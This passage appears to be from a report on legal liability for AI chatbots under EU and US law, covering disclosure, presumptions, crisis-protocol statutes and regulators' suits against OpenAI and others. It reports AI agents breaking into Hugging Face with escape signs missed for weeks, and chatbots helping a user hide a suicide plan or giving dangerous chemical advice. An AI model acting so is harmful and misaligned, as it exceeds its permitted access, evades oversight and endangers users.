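Companies chose to make most of the records described so far, but some newer laws leave them less choice. The European Union's new product liability rules let a court presume a defect when a company withholds evidence. The EU AI Act and several American states require certain records, while Utah and Texas give a defence to companies that can produce the right ones. Nearly all of these laws took effect in 2025 or later, and some are not yet in force, so judges have had little chance to interpret them.

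### The new EU Product Liability Directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* replaces product liability rules from 1985. Like them, it makes manufacturers pay for harm from defective products whether or not they were careless. Member states must write it into national law by 9 December 2026, and it covers products that reach the market from that date.

American courts still disagree about whether an AI assistant is a product. The European Union's new *Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) mostly settles the question for the EU by including software in its definition of a product. Its recitals, the introductory paragraphs that judges use to interpret the articles, name AI systems as an example of software and treat software the same whether it runs on the user's device or in the cloud. Free products count if a business supplies them, so the free version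 of ChatGPT is covered.

A company that puts its own name on a product also counts as its manufacturer. If the hardware shop offers the assistant under its own brand, the customer can sue the shop as manufacturer of the assistant and the model's developer as manufacturer of a defective component, and can collect the full damages from either. The developer is not liable if it proves that the defect came from the shop's design.

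The start date is harder to apply to an assistant than to a product that does not change after sale. Suppose a company launches an assistant in 2025, replaces its model several times, and the assistant injures someone in January 2027. Under the recitals, software becomes a new product on the day an update substantially modifies it. Unless product safety law sets its own threshold, a modification is substantial if it changes the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer's initial risk assessment did not foresee, and also creates or increases a hazard. The release notes and that first risk assessment may therefore determine which law applies. If the company successfully argues that it always expected to replace the model, the claimant is left with the 1985 rules, which do not mention software.

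### Defect and damage

A product is defective under the directive if it is less safe than the public at large is entitled to expect. Judges must consider foreseeable use, which includes misuse that is "not unreasonable under the circumstances", such as the predictable behaviour of children. A warning can't make an otherwise defective product safe, and a contract can't exclude liability to the injured person. The disclaimers that helped OpenAI defeat Walters and the terms of use it relies on against the Raines would therefore protect it much less in a European injury claim.

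The user's own fault can still reduce or eliminate the compensation, but a third party's conduct can't. If a user attacks someone with the help of a defective assistant, the victim's family can claim full compensation, though they have to show that the defect contributed to the attack.

Damage includes death, physical injury and medically recognised harm to psychological health, which the recitals limit to harm that affects the person's general state of health and could require treatment. Someone who was merely upset could not claim, but someone who developed psychosis after months of conversations could, even without a physical injury, which American negligence law seldom allows. Compensation for pain and suffering depends on national law. In a survey of the national bills updated in August 2026, the law firm Covington (2025) notes that Germany's draft allowed such compensation and that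 the Dutch draft did not expressly repeat the requirement that psychological harm be medically recognised.

The directive doesn't allow claims for financial loss alone, and companies can't claim under it. It would not cover Moffatt's air fare or Wolf River's lost contracts.

### Disclosure under Article 9

Courts in much of continental Europe have limited powers to make one side hand over documents to the other. Under Article 9, a claimant who presents enough facts and evidence to make her claim plausible can have the court order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence. The customer's copy of the chat and her hospital record would probably be enough. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the judge can restrict access to trade secrets.

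Under the recitals, a defendant may also have to create new documents by compiling or classifying the evidence it has. In a self-harm case, this could mean a table of every flag on the user's account and the action taken, instead of several million rows of raw scores. Covington reports that Denmark's draft expressly allows such orders, while Finland's draft limits them to how existing evidence is presented.

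According to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), many member states do not protect communications with a company's in-house lawyers. In those states, sending red-team reports through the legal department would therefore give them even less protection from disclosure than it does in the United States. The defendant can also ask for the claimant's evidence, such as the rest of the chat or her medical history.

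### Presumptions under Article 10

The claimant normally has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. Article 10 lets the court presume some of these, but the defendant may rebut any presumption.

| What has happened | What the court presumes | How it might apply to an assistant |
|---|---|---|
| The defendant fails to disclose evidence under Article 9 | Defect | The company refuses to produce its self-harm tests |
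| The product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this harm | Defect | The system lacks logging that the law requires |
| An obvious malfunction causes the damage in ordinary or foreseeable use | Defect | The shop's assistant tells a customer that bleach and acid are safe together |
| The product is defective, and the harm is typical of that defect | Causation | She breathes in chlorine after following the advice |
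| Proof is excessively difficult, and the claimant shows that a defect or causal link is likely | Defect, causation or both | A user develops delusions over several months of chats |

In the recitals, the example of an obvious malfunction is a glass bottle that explodes. The bleach answer seems nearly as clear, though the shop might argue that a language model that writes a false sentence is working normally.

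Excessive difficulty will probably be the most important ground in suits over suicide and delusions. The recitals mention machine learning as a source of difficulty, and a claimant does not have to explain how the AI system works, but she does have to show that the defect or the causal link is likely. This standard is lower than the high probability that many national courts require, but nobody has put a number on it. In the earlier example, a faulty version of an assistant accounted for one in three suicides among its users. A one-in-three chance would fail an American test of "more likely than not", but a European judge might consider it likely.

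National laws could widen the difference. Reed Smith points out that the Finnish and Swedish proposals describe the required difficulty in less demanding terms, and doubts that the directive permits this.

The presumption for withheld evidence is limited because Article 9 covers only evidence "at the defendant's disposal". A company that never tested its assistant, or that deleted a chat on schedule before anyone complained, can truthfully answer that it has nothing to disclose. On a literal reading, neither company has failed to comply, so the presumption applies only to companies that withhold evidence they have. A lack of test records can still hurt a company later, because once the claimant shows that a defect is likely, the company has no test results to offer in rebuttal, such as 10,000 graded test conversations.

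### The state-of-the-art defence

Under Article 11, a manufacturer avoids liability if it proves that scientific and technical knowledge was not advanced enough for anyone to discover the defect. The test is the most advanced knowledge accessible at the time, regardless of what the manufacturer knew, so a manufacturer that never looked for the defect cannot use its ignorance as a defence.

The period covered is unusually long for software because a manufacturer keeps control of its product for as long as it can send updates, and the recitals apply the defence to that whole time. If researchers describe a new way that assistants fail, the company will struggle to argue a month later that the failure was undiscoverable. The useful records are dated reviews of published research and users' complaints, with a note of what the company did about each.

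The defence looks hopeless for false answers about chemicals or medicines, which have been a known problem for years. It is more plausible for a failure that nobody had yet noticed. The weakening of safety training in long conversations must once have been such a failure. A European court would ask when anyone could have discovered that problem, which might be earlier than OpenAI did.

A manufacturer can also usually avoid liability by showing that the defect probably arose after the product went on sale, but not if the cause was its own software update or the lack of an update needed to keep the product safe. Member states may depart from the state-of-the-art defence, and Finland plans to keep excluding it.

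The deadlines for claims affect how long a company should keep records. A claimant has three years to sue from when she knew, or should have known, about the damage, the defect and who is responsible. The right to compensation normally expires ten years after the product reached the market, or 25 years if the injury was slow to appear. A company that deletes its test files after two years may have to defend the product years later without them.

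### Which countries are ready

Reed Smith found in late summer 2026 that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished. Twelve other countries had draft laws, and seven had taken first steps. Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known public progress.

Germany has since joined the first group. *Abstimmung über Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (Hausding, 2026) reports that its parliament scheduled a final vote for 8 October, and *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (Nicolas, 2026) reports that the law passed that month. Austria's government had still not put a bill before parliament on 4 December, according to *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026).

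A delay in implementing the directive matters to claimants because a person generally can't enforce a directive directly against a private company. Judges in a country that has missed the deadline must interpret its existing law to fit the directive as far as the wording allows, and the state may owe compensation for the delay. A user injured in Munich in January could therefore have a much simpler claim than one injured by the same assistant in Salzburg.

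### Krone and the gap for information

On 31 December 2016 an Austrian newspaper, the *Kronen-Zeitung*, advised readers with rheumatic pain to apply grated horseradish to the skin for two to five hours. The columnist, a member of a religious order with expertise in herbal medicine, had meant two to five minutes. A reader left it on her ankle for about three hours and had a toxic skin reaction.

She sued the publisher under the 1985 rules, and Austria's supreme court asked the EU's highest court whether the newspaper was a defective product. It was not, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment in Case C-65/20 KRONE* (2021). The advice was a service that the newspaper merely carried, and the mistake was unrelated to the characteristics of the printed paper. The old rules covered movable objects but not services, as the case note *Newspaper advice that causes damage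 is not covered* explains. The reader could still sue on other grounds, such as fault.

The new directive keeps this limit. According to its recitals, information is not a product, and the rules do not apply to the content of digital files such as e-books. Companies will surely cite *Krone* whenever an assistant gives bad advice. The bleach case is uncomfortably close to *Krone*, since both concern wrong instructions for using a separate substance.

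The claimant's best answer is that when an assistant invents a supposedly safe way to mix chemicals, the software itself produces the error by running. The mistake in the newspaper column was the columnist's, and the paper and ink were not defective. Under the recitals, software can cause damage "through its execution", and a constant supply of traffic data to a navigation system counts as part of the product, even though traffic data is information.

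A company can reply that navigation software and its data work together as one device, while a chatbot's answer about horseradish is much like a columnist's. If courts rejected that argument, a false sentence would create strict liability if a machine wrote it but not if a person did. That result is odd but not absurd, because a company can test an assistant on thousands of questions about chemicals and can't test a columnist that way.

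The Court of Justice will probably have to decide this question. Until then, claimants have good reason to plead that safeguards were missing rather than that the output was false, as Garcia did in Florida.

A claimant who loses on this point must prove fault under national law, without the directive's presumptions. In 2022 the European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to ease proof in such cases, but it withdrew the proposal in 2025. Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, discusses the resulting gaps with Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, reports that lawmakers were divided in October over bringing the rules back. One Green member argued, "If a phone charger explodes in your house, we never call it innovative", though the existing rules already cover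 chargers. Harmful advice from an assistant is the stronger case for a new law, because *Krone* may leave the injured person with only a fault claim.

### Logs and documentation under the EU AI Act

The AI Act of 2024 contains the most detailed record-keeping duties of any law discussed here, but most of them apply only to "high-risk" systems. These include AI used in hiring, education, credit scoring and policing, and AI used as a safety component in regulated products. Their providers must build in automatic event logging, keep the logs for at least six months, and write technical documentation that covers design, testing and known risks, which they must keep for ten years.

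Under the EU AI Act, an assistant that ranks job applicants is high-risk, but a general chatbot, a companion app or a shop's assistant usually is not. A company can therefore operate a companion chatbot in Europe with no duty under the Act's high-risk rules to log conversations, even if users talk to it about suicide every day.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the high-risk duties to give companies time to get the technical standards and guidelines they need. According to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*, the duties will now apply from 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and from 2 August 2028 for AI inside products. The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) notes that the amendments took effect on 27 July 2026 and also simplify the documentation that smaller companies must produce.

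These dates affect liability because of Article 10 of the Product Liability Directive. The Directive's recitals give missing logging equipment as an example of a breach that leads to a presumed defect, but only where the law requires that equipment. The AI Act as it stands does not require it for most assistants, and will not require it for high-risk ones until December 2027 at the earliest.

The Act also requires providers to tell people that they are dealing with an AI, and the Omnibus did not defer that duty, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a guide from Slovenia's communications regulator, AKOS. If a companion character claims to be human and the user later comes to harm, a claimant could argue that the product should be presumed defective because the provider breached this duty. The claimant would have to persuade the court that the rule is a safety requirement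 meant to prevent psychological injury and not just deception.

Since August 2025, developers of general-purpose models such as GPT or Claude have had to document their models, including how they tested them. For the most capable models, they must also run adversarial tests, and document and report serious incidents. These files go to regulators rather than injured users, but they are also at the developer's disposal, so a claimant can ask for them under Article 9.

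### Crisis protocols in California and New York

American states have concentrated on companion chatbots. California's SB 243, in force since 1 January 2026, forbids companies to make such chatbots available to users unless they have a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm. The protocol must include referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service, and companies must publish its details on their websites. New York's law took effect two months earlier and requires reasonable efforts to detect and respond to users' expressions of suicidal thoughts.

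| | California, SB 243 | New York |
|---|---|---|
| Crisis protocol | Required, and the company must publish it | Required |
| Reminder that the chatbot is not human | Every three hours for known minors | Every three hours for all users |
| Annual report | From July 2027 | None |
| Who can enforce it | Anyone injured by a violation | The attorney general |
| Money at stake | Actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater, plus legal fees | Up to $15,000 a day |

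At New York's maximum rate, a year without a protocol would cost about $5.5 million. California's $1,000 is small unless each missed referral counts as a separate violation, and the statute is unclear on this.

Both laws exclude bots that businesses use only for customer service, so neither covers the hardware shop. It is less certain whether they cover general assistants. California's definition depends on whether the system gives human-like replies and can meet a user's social needs over repeated conversations. ChatGPT and Gemini can do both, whatever their makers intended. The November 2026 suit against Google over a 13-year-old's conversations with Gemini relies on the California statute and may produce the first ruling on this question.

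The California report must state how many crisis referrals the company made in the previous year and describe its protocols for detecting and responding to suicidal thoughts. It must not include personal information, and the state will publish the data. A company that does not record its referrals can't complete the report. But the total, like OpenAI's count of 100 referrals to Adam Raine, will be hard to interpret, because a high number could mean that the safeguard works, that many users are in distress, or that the classifier flags harmless text such as song lyrics. The number of users and the number of missed cases would help, but the law requires neither figure.

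Publishing a protocol also creates evidence. If a company promises on its website to give a hotline number after any mention of suicide, and its log contains 30 mentions and two referrals, the claimant would have little need for an expert to show that the company didn't follow its protocol.

Washington and Oregon also passed companion-chatbot laws in 2026, which take effect in January 2027. Other recent state laws concern much larger disasters. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the biggest developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents, and New York's RAISE Act will impose similar duties from 2027. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people in a single incident, or cause over $1 billion in damage. The Tumbler Ridge shooting, with eight people murdered and 27 wounded, would not meet the casualty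 threshold.

### Negligence per se

Faegre Drinker's *Potential Challenges to State AI Laws; Senate Hearing on AI* (2025) observed that most claims in the early chatbot suits rested on long-established law, including negligence per se. In virtually every suit, the plaintiffs alleged that the system failed to detect language it was designed to detect. The companion laws make detecting such language a legal duty, which gives plaintiffs a more natural statute to cite than one that criminalizes aiding suicide.

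Under section 669 of California's Evidence Code, a court presumes that a defendant was careless if the defendant broke a statute, the breach caused the injury, the injury was of the kind the statute was meant to prevent, and the injured person belonged to the group the statute was meant to protect. The defendant can rebut the presumption by showing that it did what a sensible person who wanted to obey the law would have done.

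A user who attempts suicide after talking to a companion chatbot that had no crisis protocol easily meets the last two conditions, but causation remains difficult to prove. Failing to publish a protocol breaks SB 243 but can't have hurt a user who would never have read it. The lack of any protocol might have hurt the user, if the claimant can show that a referral or a safer reply would have changed what happened. The tests described earlier, in which an expert reruns part of the log with and without a safeguard, would help show how the chatbot's reply would have differed, but not how the user would have reacted to it.

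New York's law is a weaker basis for such a claim because the legislature gave enforcement to the attorney general, and a judge may conclude that it did not intend to allow private suits. The Raines can't use SB 243 this way because Adam died almost nine months before it took effect.

### AB 316 and the autonomy defence

California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, bars a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI "autonomously" caused the harm. Air Canada's suggestion that its chatbot was responsible for its own actions would therefore now fail in California. Under the EU directive's recitals, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour similarly remains liable for the harm that behaviour causes.

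AB 316 bars the defense that the model acted by itself, but a defendant may still dispute causation and foreseeability, or blame another person or company. OpenAI's argument in *Walters* that no developer can check every reply as the model writes it would also survive, because it concerns what reasonable care can achieve. The barred defense required no evidence, whereas a company that claims nobody could have foreseen a reply is likely to be asked how hard it looked, and only its test files can show that.

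### Utah's defence for mental health chatbots

Utah's HB 452, in force since May 2025, regulates chatbots that offer something like therapy, or that a reasonable person would believe can provide it. It imposes duties about disclosure, advertising and health data, and gives suppliers a defence that depends almost entirely on documentation.

To qualify, the supplier must write a safety policy, file it with the state and follow it. The policy has to explain how licensed therapists took part in development, how the supplier tests the chatbot before launch and regularly afterwards, how users can report harmful conversations, and how the system responds in real time to someone in acute danger. The supplier must also keep records of the underlying model, the training data and its continuing work on accuracy and safety.

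The defence appears to apply only to complaints under Utah's professional licensing law, such as practising therapy without a licence. The Shamblin family makes that accusation against OpenAI in California. The defence would not defeat an ordinary negligence claim, although the same file would be good evidence of care. ChatGPT also seems not to qualify unless OpenAI presents it as a mental health product or users reasonably see it as one. A specialised chatbot such as Ash is a more obvious candidate.

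For one of the required tests, the supplier must aim to ensure that the chatbot's output is no riskier for users than therapy with a licensed professional. Nobody has good figures for how often human therapists give harmful replies, so a supplier can document a sincere attempt at this comparison but probably can't complete it. Suppliers probably couldn't use the defence if regulators insisted on proof, but accepting any document with the right heading would reward paperwork.

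### Texas's defence for testing

Texas's HB 149, in force since January 2026, forbids developing or deploying an AI system with the intent to encourage self-harm, violence or crime. Only the attorney general can enforce it. Penalties run from $80,000 to $200,000 for each violation that the company can't cure.

A company has a defence if it discovers the violation itself, through feedback, red-teaming or other tests, or state guidelines. It can also rely on discovering the violation through an internal review if it substantially complies with NIST's profile for generative AI or a similar recognised framework. Read this way, the clause doesn't protect a company that follows the framework but never finds the violation. Summaries often list NIST compliance as a separate defence, which is broader than the clause's wording.

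Texas sensibly answers the complaint that testing only creates evidence against the company that does it, by making a bad test result part of the company's defence. Oddly, though, the statute forbids only intentional conduct. A company that intended its chatbot to encourage suicide would know this without red-teaming, and a company without that intent has probably broken no rule. The defence will matter most when the attorney general tries to infer intent from a design that kept distressed users talking.

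The company also gets 60 days to fix a violation before the attorney general can sue. Within that time, it must explain in writing how it fixed the violation, supply supporting documents and change its policies to prevent a repeat. A company can do this in a week or two if it already has version histories and a saved test set. Otherwise, it would have to build them before it could show that anything had changed.

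### Federal bills and pre-emption

Federal law can override, or pre-empt, state law. In 2025 the Senate overwhelmingly rejected a pause on state AI regulation, as Faegre Drinker notes. That November the White House had a draft executive order to challenge state AI laws in court but had reportedly put it on hold. President Trump signed a version in December. It created a Justice Department task force to bring such challenges and asked for a proposed national law that would not override states' child-safety rules. An executive order can't repeal a state statute, so SB 243 and the others stay in force unless a court strikes them down or Congress overrides them.

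The White House's legislative proposals of March 2026 would stop states from penalising developers for a third party's unlawful conduct involving their models. Depending on its wording, such a rule might end suits like those over Tumbler Ridge and Florida State University, or it might affect only fines, not victims' claims.

The AI LEAD Act, a bill that Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would make AI systems products under federal law. It would allow injured people to sue developers for defective design and missing warnings, and let states keep stronger protections.

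Federal pre-emption could affect documentation even if ordinary negligence claims survived. A federal law that overrode state rules "on AI" would remove the state-law duty to have a crisis protocol and any negligence per se claim based on it. A family could still argue that a careful company would have had a protocol, but it would have to prove this with expert testimony instead of pointing to a statute.

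### One undocumented failure in three places

In a hypothetical case, a small company launches a companion chatbot in January 2027. It runs no self-harm tests, writes no crisis protocol and deletes chats after 30 days. In February, a 24-year-old user describes a plan to kill herself. The chatbot helps her hide the plan from her flatmate and never mentions a crisis line. She survives with lasting injuries and a diagnosis of severe depression. She still has the chat on her phone, but the company has deleted its copy by the time she complains in April.

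| Where she lives | With no records | If a test file shows that the company knew of the fault and launched anyway |
|---|---|---|
| Munich | The company has little with which to rebut a presumption | It must disclose the file, which helps to prove the defect |
| Los Angeles | The missing protocol breaks SB 243 | The file supports punitive damages |
| Houston | The attorney general has little evidence of intent | The file helps to show intent, but the testing may provide a defence |

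In Munich, the chat and the user's medical records make her claim plausible, so the court orders disclosure. The company replies that it has no tests and no log. It may avoid the presumption for withheld evidence, but the court could still make it compile what exists, such as the system prompt, the model version and the dates of each change. The user then argues that proof is excessively difficult and that a defect is likely, and the company has no test results to rebut her. The state-of-the-art defence fails because other companies had published research on this problem. The company's best arguments are that, under *Krone*, her complaint is really about words, and that the chat may not have caused the harm because she may have made the plan before she opened the app. She can answer the first by complaining about the missing crisis response, since a crisis response is a software feature.

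In Los Angeles, she can sue the company directly for breaking SB 243, which it did on the day it launched without a protocol, and recover her legal fees if she wins. She doesn't need a presumption of defect for this claim. She can add negligence per se and a design claim, under which the company has to justify its design once she shows that the design caused her injury. AB 316 prevents the company from blaming the chatbot's autonomy. The deleted log is less useful to her than she might hope, because the company probably had no duty to preserve it before April. Causation is as hard to prove as in Munich, and no statute presumes it for her.

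In Houston, she cannot sue under HB 149. The attorney general would have to show that the company intentionally aimed to encourage self-harm, and an empty file suggests neglect rather than intent. She can still sue under ordinary Texas law, but for a design-defect claim she must first persuade the court that the chatbot is a product, then prove that a safer alternative design was available. Without internal documents, her expert would have to find that alternative in competitors' published protocols and test results, including those that California requires companies to post online.

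## Investigations and settlements by regulators

The attorney general in the Houston example would have a much easier case if the company had advertised its chatbot as "tested for safety". Consumer-protection laws forbid misleading claims even if the company meant no harm, and American regulators have relied heavily on these laws in cases over AI products. Two small companies, DoNotPay and Pieces Technologies, settled such cases, so no court decided whether they had broken the law. Much larger suits against OpenAI are still pending.

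### DoNotPay's untested robot lawyer

DoNotPay sold subscriptions to an online service that it called "the world's first robot lawyer". In September 2024 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer-protection agency, announced a complaint against it. The FTC alleged that DoNotPay had not tested whether the service performed as well as a human lawyer at writing legal documents and giving advice, and had not hired lawyers to check the quality of its legal features.

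The FTC expects advertisers to have a reasonable basis for a factual claim before they make it. The lack of tests was therefore enough, and the FTC did not need to find a customer who had lost a case, or even a badly drafted letter. A good result from a later test would not have excused the earlier advertising.

The FTC also challenged DoNotPay's claim that its service could check a small business's website for legal violations using only the owner's email address. DoNotPay agreed to pay $193,000, to warn people who subscribed between 2021 and 2023 about the limits of its legal features, and to stop claiming it can replace a professional unless it has evidence. The FTC made the order final in January 2025. DoNotPay neither admitted nor denied the allegations, according to ABA Journal's *'Robot lawyer' website DoNotPay settles FTC claims it couldn't deliver on promises*.

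Broader claims need more evidence. A company that says its assistant writes parking appeals as well as a lawyer could test this by asking lawyers to grade a few hundred appeals without knowing which ones the assistant wrote. "Robot lawyer" covers so many kinds of work that it is hard to think of a test that would support the claim.

### Pieces and the rate of one in 100,000

Pieces Technologies, based in Dallas, sells software that summarises patients' charts and drafts clinical notes. It advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than one per 100,000. The Texas attorney general, Ken Paxton, alleged that this rate was probably inaccurate and that advertising it might have broken the state's consumer-protection law. Pieces settled in September 2024.

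Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising* reports that at least four major Texas hospitals used the product and that Pieces had generated more than 5.4 million summaries of inpatients' records. A hospital could not judge the advertised error rate without knowing which errors Pieces counted as severe and what it divided that count by. One severe error per 100,000 summaries would mean about 54 errors in 5.4 million summaries. If the rate were one per 100,000 statements, and each summary contained 20 statements, there would be about 1,080.

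A measured error rate also depends on who looked for the errors. By the rule of three, a company would need to check about 300,000 outputs and find no severe errors to support a rate below one in 100,000. At five minutes each, this would take clinicians 25,000 hours. If the company counted only the errors doctors reported, its rate would partly reflect how often busy doctors report errors.

The settlement requires Pieces either to disclose clearly what its metrics mean or to have an outside auditor substantiate them, according to Kelley Drye's *The Eyes of Texas are on AI*. Pieces must also warn customers about known harmful uses of its products. Texas imposed no penalty, although National Law Review notes that the law allows up to $10,000 per violation.

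Pieces told the HIPAA Journal that it "vigorously denies any wrongdoing" and had stated its error rate accurately. The agreement lasts five years, though Texas can end it after one if Pieces asks. The settlement does not establish the true error rate, so a patient injured by a false summary could not use the settlement to prove that the software was unreliable.

### Replika's age checks

In 2025 Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, fined Luka €5 million. Luka is the American company behind the companion chatbot Replika, which the Garante had blocked in Italy in February 2023. The Garante found that, at the time of the block, Luka had not properly identified a legal basis for using people's data, had an inadequate privacy policy and did not check users' ages, although Luka said minors could not use the service. Luka later added age checks, but the Garante found faults in those too.

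European privacy law requires companies to be able to show that they comply, so missing documents count against them, much as missing tests counted against DoNotPay. The Garante therefore did not need to show that Replika had harmed a child.

The fine would help a family show foreseeability, though not that Replika's replies were dangerous, because from February 2023 Luka could hardly claim not to know that children might be using the chatbot.

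### Official demands for records

In September 2025 the FTC ordered seven companies to provide information about chatbots that act as companions: Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI. It asked how they test for harm before launch and monitor for it afterwards, how they approve characters, and how they make money from user engagement. It also asked what they tell parents, how they enforce age limits and what they do with personal data.

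The FTC used a power that lets it study an industry without suspecting any particular company of a violation. Such studies can take years. The agency sent similar orders to social media and video companies in December 2020 and published its report in September 2024. At that pace, a report on chatbots would appear in mid-2029, though the FTC can use what it learns to bring a case sooner.

State attorneys general have moved faster. In August 2025, 44 of them warned a group of AI companies, including Luka, to stop harming children. The Iowa Attorney General's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Demands Companies End Predatory AI Interactions with Kids* (2025) describes internal Meta documents that allowed the company's assistants to "flirt and engage in romantic roleplay with children" as young as eight. A written rule like that is far worse for a company than a single bad reply, because the company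 cannot blame the rule on the model's unpredictability.

Kentucky sued Character Technologies in January 2026. Other states can adapt the complaint to their own consumer-protection and privacy laws, according to Bloomberg Law's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots*.

On 12 June 2026 New York's attorney general served a subpoena on OpenAI for a coalition of 42 states. eWeek's *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing* reports that it demands records about advertising, user engagement, health data, the treatment of minors and older people, and sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Probed by Coalition of State Attorneys General* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it was cooperating. A subpoena gives the states an advantage over injured families, who usually have to wait for discovery to get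 company records.

Regulators can also tell a company to preserve evidence. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In August, 15 attorneys general directed OpenAI to preserve all materials relating to the intrusion, according to MLex's *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials* (2026). A company that has received such a letter will find it very hard to argue that it did not expect a lawsuit, which matters under the federal rule on lost evidence.

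### Florida's suit against OpenAI

Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued OpenAI and Altman on 1 June 2026. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) has ten counts, four of them under the consumer-protection statute that Megan Garcia also used. The others allege negligence, gross negligence, defective design, failure to warn, fraud and public nuisance (harm to the health or safety of the community).

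Florida alleges that OpenAI falsely told the public that ChatGPT was safe and had undergone adequate safety testing. It repeats the allegation that OpenAI tested GPT-4o for only a week, and says that the model needed months. It also alleges that Altman personally overruled safety staff who wanted more time, and quotes an employee who said that colleagues "planned the launch after-party prior to knowing if it was safe to launch".

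OpenAI promised a fifth of its computing power to a team working on the control of very advanced AI, but Florida also alleges that the team got only 1% to 2%, mostly on old hardware. Allocation records could prove or disprove this within a day. But the promise probably did not influence many people choosing a chatbot, so it is weak evidence that OpenAI deceived consumers.

Florida's allegation about OpenAI's board has the same problem. The state says that in December 2022 Altman assured directors that a safety panel had approved many features of GPT-4, and that the directors asked for proof and learned that the panel had not approved some of them. If true, this may help show what Altman knew, but he was not talking to customers.

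Much of Florida's evidence comes from magazine articles, former employees and private lawsuits. Florida says it pleads everything except the defendants' public statements "upon information and belief". It will need the test files to prove that OpenAI's public account of its testing was false.

One of Florida's exhibits is OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4, which warned that the model might give "advice on committing crimes". Florida uses the warning to show that OpenAI knew of the danger. OpenAI can answer that it disclosed the danger publicly, though a parent who sees an advertisement about teenagers' safety is unlikely to have read a technical report.

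In September, Uthmeier asked the court for a temporary order that, according to Law360's *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models*, would bar OpenAI from developing models without third-party guardrails and from offering ChatGPT to minors. *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI* (Perry, 2026) reports Uthmeier's argument that OpenAI has admitted it cannot regulate its own technology. No ruling on the request had been reported by early December 2026.

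### Children's data

Florida's fourth count concerns the federal Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA). Under COPPA, a general-audience service that actually knows it is collecting personal information from a child under 13 must first notify a parent and get verifiable consent. Florida argues that breaking COPPA is an unfair practice under Florida law, and is not enforcing COPPA directly.

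Florida alleges that tens of thousands of children under 13 in the state use ChatGPT, and that OpenAI must know this from widespread reporting. That may not be enough, because knowing that some users are children is different from knowing that a particular user is one. A saved memory that a user is in fourth grade would be much better evidence, especially if OpenAI kept storing what the child wrote.

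A company that tries harder to identify child users will therefore find more accounts on which it has to act. This gives it a reason not to look, just as it may have a reason not to run safety tests. But Replika's case shows that not looking is risky in Europe, where a company can be fined for lacking age checks alone.

### Eight states, then Texas and California

On 14 October 2026 Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI in their own courts. The lawsuits share lawyers and long identical passages, but judges in eight states could reach different conclusions. Bernard and Hendrix identify the main charge as making unfounded safety claims, particularly to parents, and a secondary charge as collecting children's data. The states also object to the 12+ and 13+ age ratings that OpenAI claimed for its app. They want financial penalties and court-ordered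 safeguards, according to Scripps News' *OpenAI faces lawsuits from 8 states over ChatGPT's impact on children* (2026).

*Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports OpenAI's reply that its protections for young users are "industry-leading" and that no system can be perfect. OpenAI had introduced a version called ChatGPT for Teens in August. According to OpenAI figures reported in Levy's *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (2026), nearly nine in ten teenage users use ChatGPT for learning, information, skills or productivity, and teenagers spend an average of under 15 minutes a day on it.

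These figures are little help in understanding the teenagers most at risk. If 1% of them spent four hours a day on ChatGPT and the rest spent ten minutes, the average would be just over 12 minutes. Someone who uses it for homework may also use it to talk about suicide. The figures are also new public statements that the states can check against OpenAI's usage data.

Texas also sued OpenAI and Altman in October, alleging that ChatGPT often gives harmful advice and is addictive to children, according to Law360's *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims*. California sued OpenAI in November over the Hugging Face intrusion, accusing it of deceptive safety claims, according to Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a 'public nuisance' in new lawsuit* (2026).

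California's case clearly illustrates how a deception claim compares a company's public assurances with its conduct, though it does not concern an assistant's replies to users. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it ran its experiments under strict control and constant oversight. It also alleges that OpenAI missed or ignored signs of escape for weeks, and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face reported it. Monitoring logs and staff messages from those weeks should show how constant the oversight was.

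### Why deception is easier to prove than a defect

Florida's complaint uses both theories against the same product, so it shows how they differ.

| | Deceptive practice | Defective design |
|---|---|---|
| Does ChatGPT have to be a product? | No, the statute also covers services | Yes |
| What Florida must show | A statement, omission or practice likely to mislead a reasonable consumer, to the consumer's detriment | ChatGPT is less safe than consumers expect, or its risks outweigh its benefits |
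| Individual injury | Probably unnecessary for civil penalties | Necessary, and the defect must have caused it |
| Most useful records | Advertisements, and internal test results from the same dates | Design files, logs and medical evidence |

Suppose the hardware shop advertises that it has tested its assistant's safety advice "on every product we sell". It sells 4,000 products, but its test file contains 200 questions about 60 of them. The claim was false when it was published, even if the assistant has never given a dangerous answer. A regulator can prove that with only the advertisement, the product list and the test file, while the injured customer still has to prove that a better design would have prevented her injury.

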